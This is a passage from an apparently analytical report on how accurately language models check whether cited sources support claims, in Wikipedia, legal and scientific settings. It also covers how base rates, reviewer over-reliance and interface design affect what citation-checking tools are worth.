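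The benchmark had only 66 distinct sources that the tool could fetch, and Alaexis noted that few of the claims in it were unsupported, so the 70% is probably based on a small number of faulty citations. Alaexis also chose and labelled the examples while developing the tool. It is also unclear how much the choice of model matters. Alaexis wrote on Phabricator that the open-source models were not much worse than Claude, but the script's page describes the commercial models as significantly better than its free option.

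### Accuracy on legal citations

Verma ran a much larger test, with about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit. He treated the original citations as sound and altered them to make faulty ones. The easiest faulty citations pointed to an unrelated court case. Harder ones, which he could create only for the court opinions, pointed to another case cited in the same document. The hardest kept the original case but gave a different page. The model received the paragraph around the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation gave no page, and answered yes or no with its reasons.

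All fourteen model configurations found at least 93% of the unrelated cases. For cases cited in the same document, the detection rate was between 73.6% and 93.0%. The wrong pages were much harder, as these results for six of the configurations show:

| Model | Wrong pages detected, opinions | False alarms, opinions | Wrong pages detected, briefs | False alarms, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
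| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.5% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

GPT-4o found the most wrong pages in court opinions, but it also flagged about a third of the sound citations there. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely flagged a sound citation but missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong pages. Newer models did not always do better. For example, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning found fewer wrong pages than GPT-5.

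Verma does not claim that his altered citations resemble the mistakes people make. A wrong page from the right case is still a good test of whether a model checks for the specific claim, because the text concerns the same dispute and often the same area of law. The false alarm rates may be somewhat too high, since court opinions can contain real citation errors, and correctly flagging one would be counted as a false alarm. The detection rates may be too low, because some altered citations could support their claims by chance.

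Verma then gave the models stricter instructions to look for any quoted words on the cited page and not accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. In court opinions, GPT-4.1's detection rate for wrong pages rose from 38.4% to 66.2%, while its false alarm rate rose from 11.2% to 22.7%. Verma concludes that the instructions made the models more sceptical but no more selective, which seems too harsh, because the detection rate on court opinions rose by more than the false alarm rate in 13 of the 14 configurations. Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate rose by 15 percentage points and its false alarm rate by only one. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarm rate tripled to 36.4%.

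### The GANDR audit and the meaning of kappa

In 2026, Qian and colleagues tested GANDR's audit on 148 claims from GANDR's own legal answers. The auditing model was an open NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, probably much smaller than the leading commercial models. Two annotators with legal training labelled each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited, without seeing the tool's verdict. They agreed on 131 claims, and the researchers used those labels as the answer key. The tool's label matched theirs on 60 of the 131, or 45.8%.

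Some of those matches would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if both sides had assigned their labels at random, each using every label as often as they actually did:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The tool agreed with the annotators on 45.8% of claims, and about 25% agreement would be expected by chance, as implied by its kappa of 0.275. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so the tool's agreement was poor. The "miscited" label was the least reliable. The annotators agreed with it on 15 of 35 claims.

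The tool did better at the simpler task of separating supported claims from all others. It flagged 87.5% of the claims the annotators judged faulty, and 80.2% of its flags were right. Those rates imply that it flagged 77 of 88 faulty claims and 19 of 43 sound ones, a false alarm rate of 44%.

Neither rate would hold in ordinary use. The researchers drew 37 claims from each of the tool's four verdicts, so the tool had flagged three-quarters of the sample. If it flags a smaller share of claims in practice, which seems likely, its detection and false alarm rates will both be lower. The annotators also judged the claims as the tool had split them, so the test could not reveal anything the tool had left out.

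### Accuracy on web pages and scientific papers

Leung and colleagues published their comparison of models in July 2026. They generated a long report on 25 subjects, including beekeeping and black holes, and planted errors in many of its claims. Only 18.4% of the resulting 624 pairs of claim and source counted as supported. On factual support, the models' kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest.

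The models rejected between about 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the kind of alteration. They caught almost every claim that reversed the truth, and did worst with claims that were understated, were credited to the wrong person or organisation, or mixed true and false details. Their more common mistake was to reject good citations, with false alarm rates from 18.3% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. Leung and colleagues also count "supported" as the positive result, so they report these false alarms as false negatives.

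The labels in this test are not fully independent of the models. A human reviewed every decision, but only after the panel of six models had made it. A reviewer who sees that six models agree may accept a shared mistake, which is the same over-reliance that a support check can cause. Two of the eight models tested were also on the panel.

The most recent figures for scientific papers come from Mocan and colleagues (September 2026). Their tool, using the model gpt-5.6-terra, gave the same label as a human annotator for 71% of 145 citations in eight manuscripts. The annotator worked alone, without seeing the tool's verdicts, and found most of the citations sound. The tool gave the label "partially supported" in 25 of 118 cases where the annotator chose "supported". If 118 counts all the citations the annotator labelled "supported", as the wording suggests, a program that always answered "supported"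 would have matched the annotator on 81% of the citations. The 71% is therefore a poor measure of whether the tool can find faulty citations.

The same researchers tested the model on four public datasets, giving it the right evidence passages so that the results depended only on its judgement. Because these datasets have no label for partial support, they scored each one twice, counting the model's "partially supported" verdicts first as "supported" and then as "not enough information".

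| Dataset | What it contains | Accuracy, partial counted as supported | Accuracy, partial counted as not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Claims and abstracts, with clear contradictions | 91% | 65% |
| SCitance | False claims written by a language model, often with an obvious "not" | 78% | 60% |
| Citation-Integrity | Real biomedical citations, including subtle errors | 72% | 32% |
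| SciCiteVal | Constructed errors, with short excerpts from the source | 66% | 39% |

On the real biomedical citations that Sarol and colleagues labelled, the same model's accuracy is either 72% or 32%, depending on how the researchers count one label, so a headline accuracy figure means little without the counting rule. In a smaller run on 100 of these citations, at medium reasoning effort, accuracy fell from 73% to 64% when the model received the passages the tool had selected instead of the right ones. With the right passages, cheaper models scored between 59% and 65%, and changing gpt-5.6-terra's reasoning effort made almost no difference.

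None of these tests includes a model newer than gpt-5.6-terra. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better, but it is hard to predict by how much, because Verma found that newer and larger models sometimes missed more.

### Types of error

Some mistakes come from missing information. Two of gpt-oss-20b's five errors on sound citations occurred because the publication dates had been lost. Mistakes of this kind are the easiest to fix, because the software can pass the date and author to the model along with the text.

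In two other cases, the researcher on Wikimedia Phabricator thought the model was too strict about minor details. One source did not state that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American, and another left out the name of a character's father. The model was right that the details were missing, but an editor who knew the subject would have accepted the citations. Reviewers who tried Mocan and colleagues' tool similarly complained that small differences in terminology often led to a verdict of partial support. One of them would have upgraded about a third of those verdicts to "supported".

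The fifth case involved an inference from a few examples in the source to "many" in the claim, and the researcher was unsure whether that was a fair summary. Wikipedia forbids original research, including conclusions that don't appear in the sources, so a check there has to be stricter than one on a scientific paper, where readers expect authors to interpret what they cite. The prompt needs to specify which standard applies.

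The opposite problem occurs when the source is more cautious than the passage citing it. A source may say that a drug might help, or that one researcher believes it does, while the citing passage says that it helps. Alaexis recalled seeing Wikipedia citations like this and would label them partly supported, but wasn't sure that the benchmark contained any, so the benchmark's 70% detection rate may not cover such cases. Mocan and colleagues' adjustment for cautious language doesn't help either, because it is based on caution in the citing passage.

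Partial support is hard to judge even without hedging. In a Wikipedia article on immigration to the United States, one reference supported most of the sentence it was cited for, but not the statement that an increase was "the lowest three-year increase in decades". A tool with only two labels has to mark this citation as either sound or faulty, and both labels are misleading. If the tool has a label for partial support, the reviewer still needs to know which part of the sentence is unsupported.

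Verma's wrong pages show the most dangerous error, which is accepting a source because it is on the right topic. Reviewers will usually correct a false alarm when they read the source, but they are less likely to open a source that the model has accepted.

### How far human labellers agree

All these accuracy figures compare the model with human labels, and people disagree too. Qian and colleagues' two annotators chose the same one of four labels for 88.5% of the claims (kappa 0.846). This agreement is high, but both annotators were collaborators on the project and may have shared its assumptions. A model can match at most one of them on the other 11.5%, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed about 94%. Human disagreement does not explain GANDR's score of 45.8%, which is far below that limit and was measured after the researchers had removed the disputed claims.

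In other tests, disagreement between people could account for more of the apparent error. Verma had three legal analysts label 23 citations from each of his two collections. They agreed with his labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. All three labelled ten of the citations in each set, and they all agreed with each other on nine from the opinions and eight from the briefs. But for the briefs, a version of kappa for three people was −0.07, meaning slightly less agreement than expected by chance.

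Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose two reviewers each call nine of ten citations sound and one faulty, but choose different ones as faulty. They agree on eight of the ten. Two people who labelled 90% of citations sound at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or −0.11. Verma preferred a measure that is less sensitive to this imbalance, and it gave 0.85. With only ten citations, neither number is reliable.

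Labellers can also apply different rules. One claim said that future missions may coat spacecraft walls with paint made from radiation-resistant fungi. The source discussed such paints in connection with space travel but did not mention future missions, and the Wikimedia researcher labelled the claim "no". Alaexis used the partial category for everything neither clearly supported nor clearly unsupported, and might well have put this citation there. A model that answered "partly supported" would then be marked wrong on the researcher's dataset and right on Alaexis's.

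Using a second model instead of a human to check the judge doesn't establish how often the judge is wrong. In the audit for *OpenBioRQ*, the second model judge rejected fewer citations than the first overall, but more in one group of 97 citations (64.9%, compared with 56.7%).

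## What flags and clean verdicts are worth

To judge how far to believe a flag or a clean verdict, a reviewer needs to know the base rate, the share of citations in the batch that are faulty, as well as the tool's detection rate. Most flags will be on sound citations if faults are rare, and many of the citations the tool passes will be faulty if faults are common.

### How often citations fail

The estimate that one in six quotations in medical journals is wrong comes from Baethge and Jergas, who pooled 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations published between 1984 and 2022. The average error rate was 16.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0%. About half of the errors were major, and the rate did not fall over the four decades. Rates in single studies vary much more widely, and the researchers calculate that a new study of the same kind could find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

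Citations added by new Wikipedia editors seem to have more problems. The Wikimedia researcher labelled the sample in order of editor experience, so the first 51 citations all came from editors with fewer than ten edits. About 30% of the sources supported the whole claim, 25% supported part of it, and 25% did not support it. The rest were not in English, were behind a paywall, or were on broken pages. Alaexis, who tested the Wikipedia script, reports a much lower rate, with genuine problems in roughly one of every 20 to 50 references checked. The researcher agreed on Wikimedia Phabricator that Alaexis's rate is probably closer to the rate for Wikipedia as a whole.

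Careful authors make these mistakes too. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, describes checking a draft set of criteria for AI systems that grade other AI systems. Each of the draft's 15 quantitative claims had to be supported by a word-for-word quotation from its source, and five were not. The source contradicted one of the five, and the other four were broader than the evidence. Gozel had read the papers and was under no deadline, so regards this as the rate under favourable conditions. With only 15 claims, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to nearly 60%.

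### Why the rates differ

The rate of faulty citations depends on what counts as a fault. In *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) showed 2,648 researchers a real citation of their own work and asked how well the work supported the statement. Of these researchers, 62.4% said it fully supported the statement, 29.5% said it partially did, 6.5% said it was unrelated, and 1.6% said it contradicted the statement. The fault rate is 37.6% if a citation needs full support, but 8.1% if partial support is enough.

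The same survey asked whether the citation was appropriate, and 16.6% of respondents said it was not. Of those who thought the citation oversimplified their work, 43.7% still called it appropriate. Only about 2% of the people invited took part, so the respondents may not be typical. The researchers attribute the low response rate mainly to spam filters. Wakeling and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines, and suspect that earlier studies disagree largely because their methods differ.

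The error rate also depends on whether it is calculated per reference or per citation, because authors often cite a reference more than once (1.56 times on average in the studies that reported it). Suppose a set of papers has 100 references, cites them 156 times, and gets 26 of those citations wrong. The error rate is 26% per reference but 17% per citation. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put the total error rate at 25.4%, based on 28 studies. In 2025 they recounted those studies per citation, estimating the number of citations where a study had reported only references, and got 17.0%. The drop comes from the change in counting, not from more accurate citation.

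Some studies report the share of articles with at least one error, which is even higher. Wakeling and colleagues give an average of 34 references for a social science article. If each reference independently had a 4% chance of being faulty, three-quarters of articles would contain at least one faulty citation.

AI-written text has its own base rates, which depend on the model. In the *OpenBioRQ* audit, the AI judge rated 20.2% of Qwen3.6's real citations as not supporting the claim, compared with 13.1% of DeepSeek-V4's. The rate across all 4,649 citations from three models was 15.9%.

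Reviewers can't use researchers' test sets to judge what a flag or a clean verdict is worth, because those sets contain faults added on purpose. In the test set that Liu and colleagues built, about 65% of the 1,453 citations are wrong.

### A thousand citations

Suppose that 4% of 1,000 citations are faulty, which is within the range Alaexis reports. Suppose also that a tool flags 70% of faulty citations, the rate reported for the Wikipedia script, and wrongly flags 15% of sound ones. It would flag 28 of the 40 faulty citations and 144 of the 960 sound ones, so only 28 of its 172 flags, or 16%, would be right. The other 828 citations would get a clean verdict, and 12 of those verdicts would be wrong.

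This fits what Alaexis tells users of the script, that most flags they see will be false. The tool finds 28 faults, or one in every 36 citations checked, which is also within the reported range.

The next table shows the same calculation for two other batches. One has roughly the average error rate of medical journals. In the other, 25% of citations are faulty, which is similar to the share of unsupported claims among the new Wikipedia editors. Some numbers are rounded.

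| Out of 1,000 citations | 4% faulty | 17% faulty | 25% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty citations flagged | 28 | 119 | 175 |
| Sound citations flagged | 144 | 125 | 113 |
| **Share of flags that are right** | 16% | 49% | 61% |
| Faulty citations passed | 12 | 51 | 75 |
| Clean verdicts in total | 828 | 756 | 712 |
| **Share of clean verdicts that are wrong** | 1.4% | 6.7% | 10.5% |

The tool is the same in all three columns. When 25% of citations are faulty, its flags are much more likely to be right, but more than one in ten of its clean verdicts is wrong.

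The arithmetic is easier to see in odds. At a base rate of 4%, the odds that a citation is faulty are 40 to 960, or 1 to 24. A flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate:

0.70 / 0.15 = 4.7

A clean verdict multiplies them by the share of faulty citations that the tool passes, divided by the share of sound ones that it passes:

(1 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.35

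Neither number depends on the base rate. A clean verdict from this tool always cuts the odds of a fault to about a third of what they were. In the 4% column, 98.6% of clean verdicts are right, only slightly more than the 96% of citations that were sound before anyone ran the tool.

For the same reason, the share of correct flags in a published test can mislead. In the test of GANDR's audit, 80.2% of the flags were right, but about two-thirds of the claims in that sample were faulty. If only 4% of the claims had been faulty, with the same detection and false alarm rates, about 8% of the flags would have been right.

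All of this assumes that a tool's detection and false alarm rates stay the same from one batch to the next. They may not, because new editors may make cruder mistakes than experienced researchers, and in Verma's legal tests the detection rate depended heavily on the kind of fault.

### Flags and clean verdicts in a cancer database

In *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable flags and clean verdicts were on real entries from CIViC, a public database. Each CIViC entry makes a claim about a genetic variant in cancer and links it to a paper. They trained a small model for the task and ran it three times on each entry. They counted an entry as flagged unless all three answers agreed with it. They then reviewed 90 randomly chosen entries by hand, flagged or not.

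| | Entries | Entries with errors | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 4 | 28.6% |
| Not flagged | 76 | 3 | 3.9% |
| All | 90 | 7 | 7.8% |

These numbers give a detection rate of 57% (4 of 7) and a false alarm rate of 12% (10 of 83), similar to those for the Wikipedia script. Both rates are rough because the sample contained only seven errors. An expert also reviewed every flagged entry in the wider set. Of the 245 the expert could assess, 91 (37.1%) needed revision, were already awaiting it, or had been rejected. Some of these had become outdated when the database changed its format, which is different from misreading a paper.

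Reisle and colleagues estimate that editors could find 57.2% of the errors by reviewing the 15.6% of entries that the model flags, which is a good use of their time. By the same estimate, about 43% of the errors are in entries with a clean verdict. The researchers could estimate this only because their random sample included such entries. A team that reviews only flagged entries can learn how many flags are false, but not how many errors the tool has missed.

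### What the reviewer reads

So far the calculation covers only the tool. How many faults remain in the end depends on which sources the reviewer opens. Let p be the base rate and s the detection rate. Let f be the share of flagged citations whose sources the reviewer reads, and u the share of unflagged ones. If reading a source always reveals the fault, the share of all citations that are faulty and remain unnoticed is:

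p × [s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × (1 − u)]

The first part in the square brackets covers faults that the tool flagged but the reviewer did not look into, and the second covers faults that both the tool and the reviewer missed. The false alarm rate does not appear because false alarms take up reading time but leave no faults behind. They can still do harm indirectly, by lowering f, if a reviewer tires of them and stops reading flagged sources.

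With 1,000 citations, a base rate of 4% and a detection rate of 70%, the results are:

| What the reviewer reads | Sources read | Faults left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40 |
| A random 172 citations | 172 | 33 |
| Half of the flagged citations | 86 | 26 |
| All of the flagged citations | 172 | 12 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 0 |

A reviewer with time to read only 172 of the 1,000 sources finds far more faults by reading the flagged ones than by picking at random. Five out of six flags are false, but the reviewer still finds a fault in about every six sources read, compared with one in every 25 at random. However, a reviewer who would have read all 1,000 sources, and now reads only the flagged ones, misses 12 faults they would otherwise have found.

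If a reviewer works without the tool and reads a random share r of the sources, the faults left are p × (1 − r). If the reviewer reads only flagged sources, the faults left are p × (1 − s). The two are equal when r equals s, which is 70% for this tool. Reading only flagged sources therefore leaves fewer faults if the reviewer would otherwise have read less than 70% of the sources, and more if they would have read more.

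Few reviewers come anywhere near 70%, which seems to favour the tool strongly, but reviewers don't choose citations at random. Fang and colleagues' interviews showed that they look up the few that the argument rests on. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 citations are of that kind, and two of them are faulty. A reviewer without the tool reads those 50 sources, finds both faults and leaves 38 elsewhere. If the same reviewer reads only flagged sources instead, the total number of faults left falls from 38 to 12, but an average of 0.6 remain among the 50 citations that matter most, instead of none.

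Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the other faults matter. In an earlier study by Baethge, which he and Jergas cite, 21% of wrong quotations were rated as highly important to the citing paper's message, 74% as of intermediate importance and 5% as negligible. This suggests that faults outside the core argument are worth finding. The reviewer can get both benefits by reading the 50 key sources whatever the verdict, plus any others that are flagged, which takes about 213 readings and leaves about 11 faults undetected.

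The assumption that reading always reveals the fault is too generous. If a reader notices only 80% of the faults in the sources they open, reading all the flagged citations finds about 22 faults and leaves 18. The rate may also depend on the verdict, because a reader who has just seen a flag is looking for a problem, while one who opens a source after a clean verdict may skim it for the matching sentence. The formula can use a separate rate for each group, but measuring those rates would take an experiment.

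### How experiments measure reliance

The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of the model's verdicts that the person accepts. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's view of their own competence affects their use of AI, calls it the agreement fraction. Researchers can compare this rate with the share of verdicts that are correct. If people accept 95% of the verdicts and only 80% are correct, they are accepting too many.

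However, even when the share of verdicts a reviewer accepts matches the share that are correct, the reviewer may still be accepting the wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer in the 4% example reads all 172 flagged citations, judges each one correctly, and accepts all 828 clean verdicts without reading the sources. This reviewer misses every fault that the tool missed, but the two shares are still close, because the reviewer accepts 856 of the 1,000 verdicts (85.6%) and 844 (84.4%) are correct.

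A more direct measure is the reviewer's accuracy on the cases where the model is wrong. The model makes 156 mistakes, and the same reviewer scores 92% on them by correcting all 144 wrong flags but none of the 12 wrong clean verdicts. Experiments on citation checking therefore need to report the two kinds of mistake separately, because one average can hide a failure to catch wrong clean verdicts, which matters most.

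Reviewers' accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong also can't show whether the model caused their mistakes. A reviewer who accepts a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI advice and found that ten defined over-reliance to include every case where a person accepts wrong advice.

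To find out whether the model is to blame, researchers need to know what the person thought beforehand. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures for experiments in which people decide, see the advice, and then decide again:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the right answer.
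- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the right answer.

Low relative AI reliance is a sign of under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance is a sign of over-reliance. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 citations as sound or faulty, sees the model's verdicts and revises some of the judgements:

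| First judgement | Model's verdict | Citations | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | Right on all 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches to the right answer on 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the right answer on 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Wrong on all 5 |

Relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The tool seems to have helped, since the reviewer's accuracy rises from 75% to 84%, but the model alone would have scored 85%, and a reviewer who made the right choice at every disagreement would have reached 95%. Another common measure, the switch fraction, is the share of all disagreements in which the person switches to the model's answer. Here it is 21 out of 30, or 70%, but it doesn't separate the 15 good switches from the 6 bad ones.

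Relative self-reliance is often measured on few cases, because a case counts only if the model is wrong and the person is right. To get more cases, researchers can plant more errors than a real tool would make, but participants may then notice how often the model fails and become more careful than they would be at work. A reviewer who opened 100 of the citations with clean verdicts in the 4% example would find only one or two faults, and might reasonably conclude that the next 100 didn't need opening.

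*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides the lost accuracy differently, into loss from relying on the model too much or too little overall and loss from failing to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A reviewer who opens too few sources needs to open more. If the reviewer already opens a sensible number but picks the wrong ones, they need better clues about where the model fails.

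The paired measures have a drawback that is especially serious for citation checking. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a decision before showing the advice. In a citation experiment, that means participants have to look at the source first. A reviewer using a real tool usually sees the verdict straight away and may never open the source, so the procedure removes the behaviour that researchers want to study. Four of the experiments included a design that showed the advice from the start. This design has no first decision to compare with, but researchers can compare participants with a second group that works without the model. They can also record whether each participant opened the source, which none of these measures captures.

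## What the reviewer sees on the screen

Two tools can run the same support check but show the reviewer different things. One might print "supported" next to the claim, with a link to the source, while another might open the source at the relevant passage without showing a verdict. This difference affects how often reviewers open a source and how much of it they read, and therefore how many of the model's mistakes they catch.

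Six tools cover most of the choices, and three of them are scripts that volunteers wrote for Wikipedia. Alaexis's script adds a sidebar to the article. The editor clicks a citation and then a "Verify" button, and gets a verdict with an explanation. An earlier script, *Source Verification AI Assistant* by Phlsph7 (2023), quotes sentences from the source that may support the claim and leaves the verdict to the editor. Anne drew's *Veracity* makes a table of passages and their citations for people reviewing candidates for Good Article and Featured Article, Wikipedia's two marks of quality.

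The other three come from researchers. RefVerifier, by Mocan and colleagues, checks a manuscript for a peer reviewer. *RefLens* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool that makes a card for each citation. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SVS, which compares an AI-written summary with its source documents and colours each sentence by how well the documents support it.

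| Tool | What appears with the claim | Verdict | What one run covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaexis's script | Explanation | Supported, partially supported or not supported | One citation |
| Phlsph7's script | Quoted sentences | None intended | One claim |
| Veracity | Link or reference | None, the reviewer fills it in | A sample from the article |
| RefLens | Summary of the source and quotations | A rating of the citation's validity, with reasons | A whole paper |
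| RefVerifier | Explanation, passages and the source itself | One of four labels | A whole manuscript |
| SVS | Source documents with coloured sentences | One of three labels for each part of a sentence | A whole summary |

### The source beside the claim or one click away

Few people follow links to sources. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, cites earlier work in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. The study's own experiment put the evidence on the same screen as the task, and participants reported using it whether or not they also had an explanation. *HANSEL* (2026), an interface for checking AI agents that browse the web, displays the pages behind an agent's answer. Participants used those pages in all 56 trials, in 54 of them immediately after reading the answer. People in an experiment know they are there to check, so rates in ordinary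 work would probably be lower.

Putting the source on the same screen saves the reviewer from finding the file and switching between windows. In the survey by Fang and colleagues, 28 of the 203 reviewers asked for a feature like this, such as a pop-up card or a sidebar. The reviewer still has just as much to read, and a cramped pane can make reading harder. Six people who tried *HANSEL* moved pages to a separate browser window because the built-in view was too small, though two of them blamed the video-call software used in the study.

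With Alaexis's script, an editor who wants to read the source has to leave the article. This also makes it hard to find out which verdicts were wrong. Alaexis wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that asking editors for their own judgement isn't practical, because by the time they have investigated a flag they have gone to another page. Alaexis suggested looking instead for citations edited soon after a check. Those edits could show which flags were useful, but they wouldn't reveal wrong clean verdicts that editors accepted, because those editors would leave the citation unchanged.

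Phlsph7's script requires the editor to paste in the text of the source. Later tools fetch the text automatically, which is more convenient, but pasting it in means the editor has at least opened the source.

### A highlighted passage or the whole document

Highlighting saves the reviewer from searching the source. How much else the reviewer reads depends partly on how the screen displays the rest of the text. RefVerifier scrolls the cited paper to the passage and leaves the surrounding page visible. SVS shrinks text it classifies as irrelevant into small placeholders, and *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface for questions about research papers, greys out everything except the supporting evidence. If the model has missed a qualification, a reviewer is less likely to notice it in shrunken or greyed-out text.

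*HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link facts in a question to the places where an AI answer uses them. Participants judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions were right. Highlights cut their average time by nearly a quarter, to 47 seconds. They also made participants better at recognizing right answers but worse at recognizing wrong ones, of which participants correctly identified only about 55%. For a citation checker, these benefits don't justify missing more errors if most of the remaining errors are ones the model has approved.

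Another way to save reading is to show the best evidence first. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), participants saw sentences one at a time and could stop when they had enough. They reached the right verdict in 94% of cases when a model had ranked the sentences, compared with 74% when it had only selected them, and they read 2.5 sentences on average instead of 3.9. Most of the difference came from people giving up less often. The study counts any sentence beyond those needed for the verdict as "over-reading". That makes sense when one sentence is enough for a verdict, but a reviewer who stops at the first sentence that matches the claim won't see a limitation further down the list.

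The colour of the highlights may matter too. In *eTracer* (2026), 30 people compared AI answers with their sources in three displays. One had no highlights, one marked supporting sentences in green, and the third also marked contradicting sentences in red. Human annotators chose the highlights, so they contained no model errors. The researchers suspect that green highlights alone led people to overlook conflicting evidence by making them think there was nothing else to find. But the difference was small and could be due to chance.

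Phlsph7's script looks only for supporting sentences, while RefLens and SVS also look for contradicting passages. In one of its published examples, the script was given the claim that a school was the last high school seminary in Ohio before it closed in 1990, and it returned four sentences. The first describes the school as the only Roman Catholic one of its kind in the state, which is narrower than the claim. The second concerns schools run by one religious institute, and the other two are about the difficulty of finding priests and teachers. An editor who skims the four quotations may think the claim is well supported.

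### Verdicts shown, delayed or left out

Showing the verdict can save the most reading, because the reviewer may not open the source at all, but it may also influence reviewers who do. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), assessors judged whether documents supported AI-written answers. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they started from scratch and 72% when they started from GPT-4o's labels and corrected them. The assessors may have deferred to GPT-4o, or its labels may have helped them avoid mistakes. Where GPT-4o and an assessor disagreed, another human judge agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessor, so at least some of the extra agreement may be real improvement.

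A tool can also delay the model's answer. In *VArify* (2026), a system for checking AI answers about food science, users see a summary of the context and a graph of the retrieved evidence before the answer appears, so they can form their own expectation first. The system is designed for researchers who have set aside time to check, and the paper leaves open whether it reduces their effort or only moves it elsewhere.

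Leaving the verdict out is harder than it seems. Phlsph7 tells editors to confirm that the quoted sentences are in the source and that they support the claim. But most of the published replies introduce the quotations as the sentences "that support the claim", which is already a verdict. In another example, about the YouTuber MrBeast, the reply begins by saying that the source supports the claim.

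Veracity avoids the problem by providing empty columns for the reviewer's findings. Its published example covers 16 of the 94 citations in Wikipedia's article on encyclopaedias, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The reviewer noted that one source gives a price of 970 livres, while the article gives 980. That citation is to a page of a book and has no web link, so an automatic tool would probably have skipped it.

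Sampling saves reading by leaving most citations unchecked. If 4% of an article's citations were faulty, a random sample of 16 would contain at least one fault only about half the time (1 − 0.96<sup>16</sup> = 48%). But the reviewer knows that the other 78 are unchecked. If a model had marked those 78 as clean, the reviewer might treat them as checked, although some could still be faulty.

### Explanations and confidence scores

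An explanation saves the reviewer from working out how a passage relates to the claim, but the reviewer can also read the explanation instead of the passage. A RefLens card rates the citation's purpose, validity and importance, and gives reasons for each. It then shows a summary of the source and the quotations the model relied on. A reviewer could read the whole card and feel familiar with a paper they have never opened. The screen in *SemanticCite* is similar, with a colour-coded label, a confidence score, an explanation and a ranked list of passages.

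*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a tool for experts who check data that a model has extracted from papers. It shows the three best-matching paragraphs with the shared words in bold, and the model explains its answer only if the user asks. An expert who finds the paragraphs clear doesn't have to read an explanation, whereas a RefLens card makes the evidence easier to skip than the explanation.

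Confidence scores are meant to show reviewers where to focus, which works only if the tool's mistakes are concentrated among its low scores. Reviewers also need to know what the score measures. SCILIRE shows how closely the extracted text matches the wording of the source, which reviewers can easily check by eye. But a claim can share most of its words with a source and still misrepresent it, as with the 1980 letter on addiction. In Fang and colleagues' survey, only five of the 203 reviewers asked to see the AI's confidence.

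### One citation on request or the whole text at once

Wikipedia already shows a small popup with the details of a reference when a reader points at its number. Wikimedia's *Consider the reference popup as an entry point* proposes letting readers use that popup to ask whether the source backs the claim. If the source appears not to back it, they would get clear steps for dealing with the problem, which might also draw them into editing.

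When a tool checks citations only on request, people don't see flags on claims that don't interest them. But someone has to be curious or suspicious enough to request a check, and the reviewers whom Fang and colleagues interviewed skipped claims that seemed reasonable. People also have to know that the tool exists, and Alaexis's script had 14 active users in early 2026.

A batch check can run before anyone suspects a problem, and it can display only the citations that the model flags as doubtful. Wikimedia's *Deploy Source Verification as an experimental suggestion* describes a plan to do this for editors with at least 250 edits. They would see a suggestion when a source may not support a claim, and could then decide what to do. Wikimedia also plans to record how they respond. Its *Build PoC for integrating LLM-generated Source Verification suggestions into Suggestion Mode* records that a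 developer shared an early version inside Wikipedia's visual editor in August 2026.

Showing only doubtful citations saves a lot of reading, but it makes an unflagged citation hard to interpret. The model may have found that the source supports the claim, or the software may never have obtained the source, as often happens on Wikipedia. A separate mark for "not checked" would distinguish these cases but make the screen busier.

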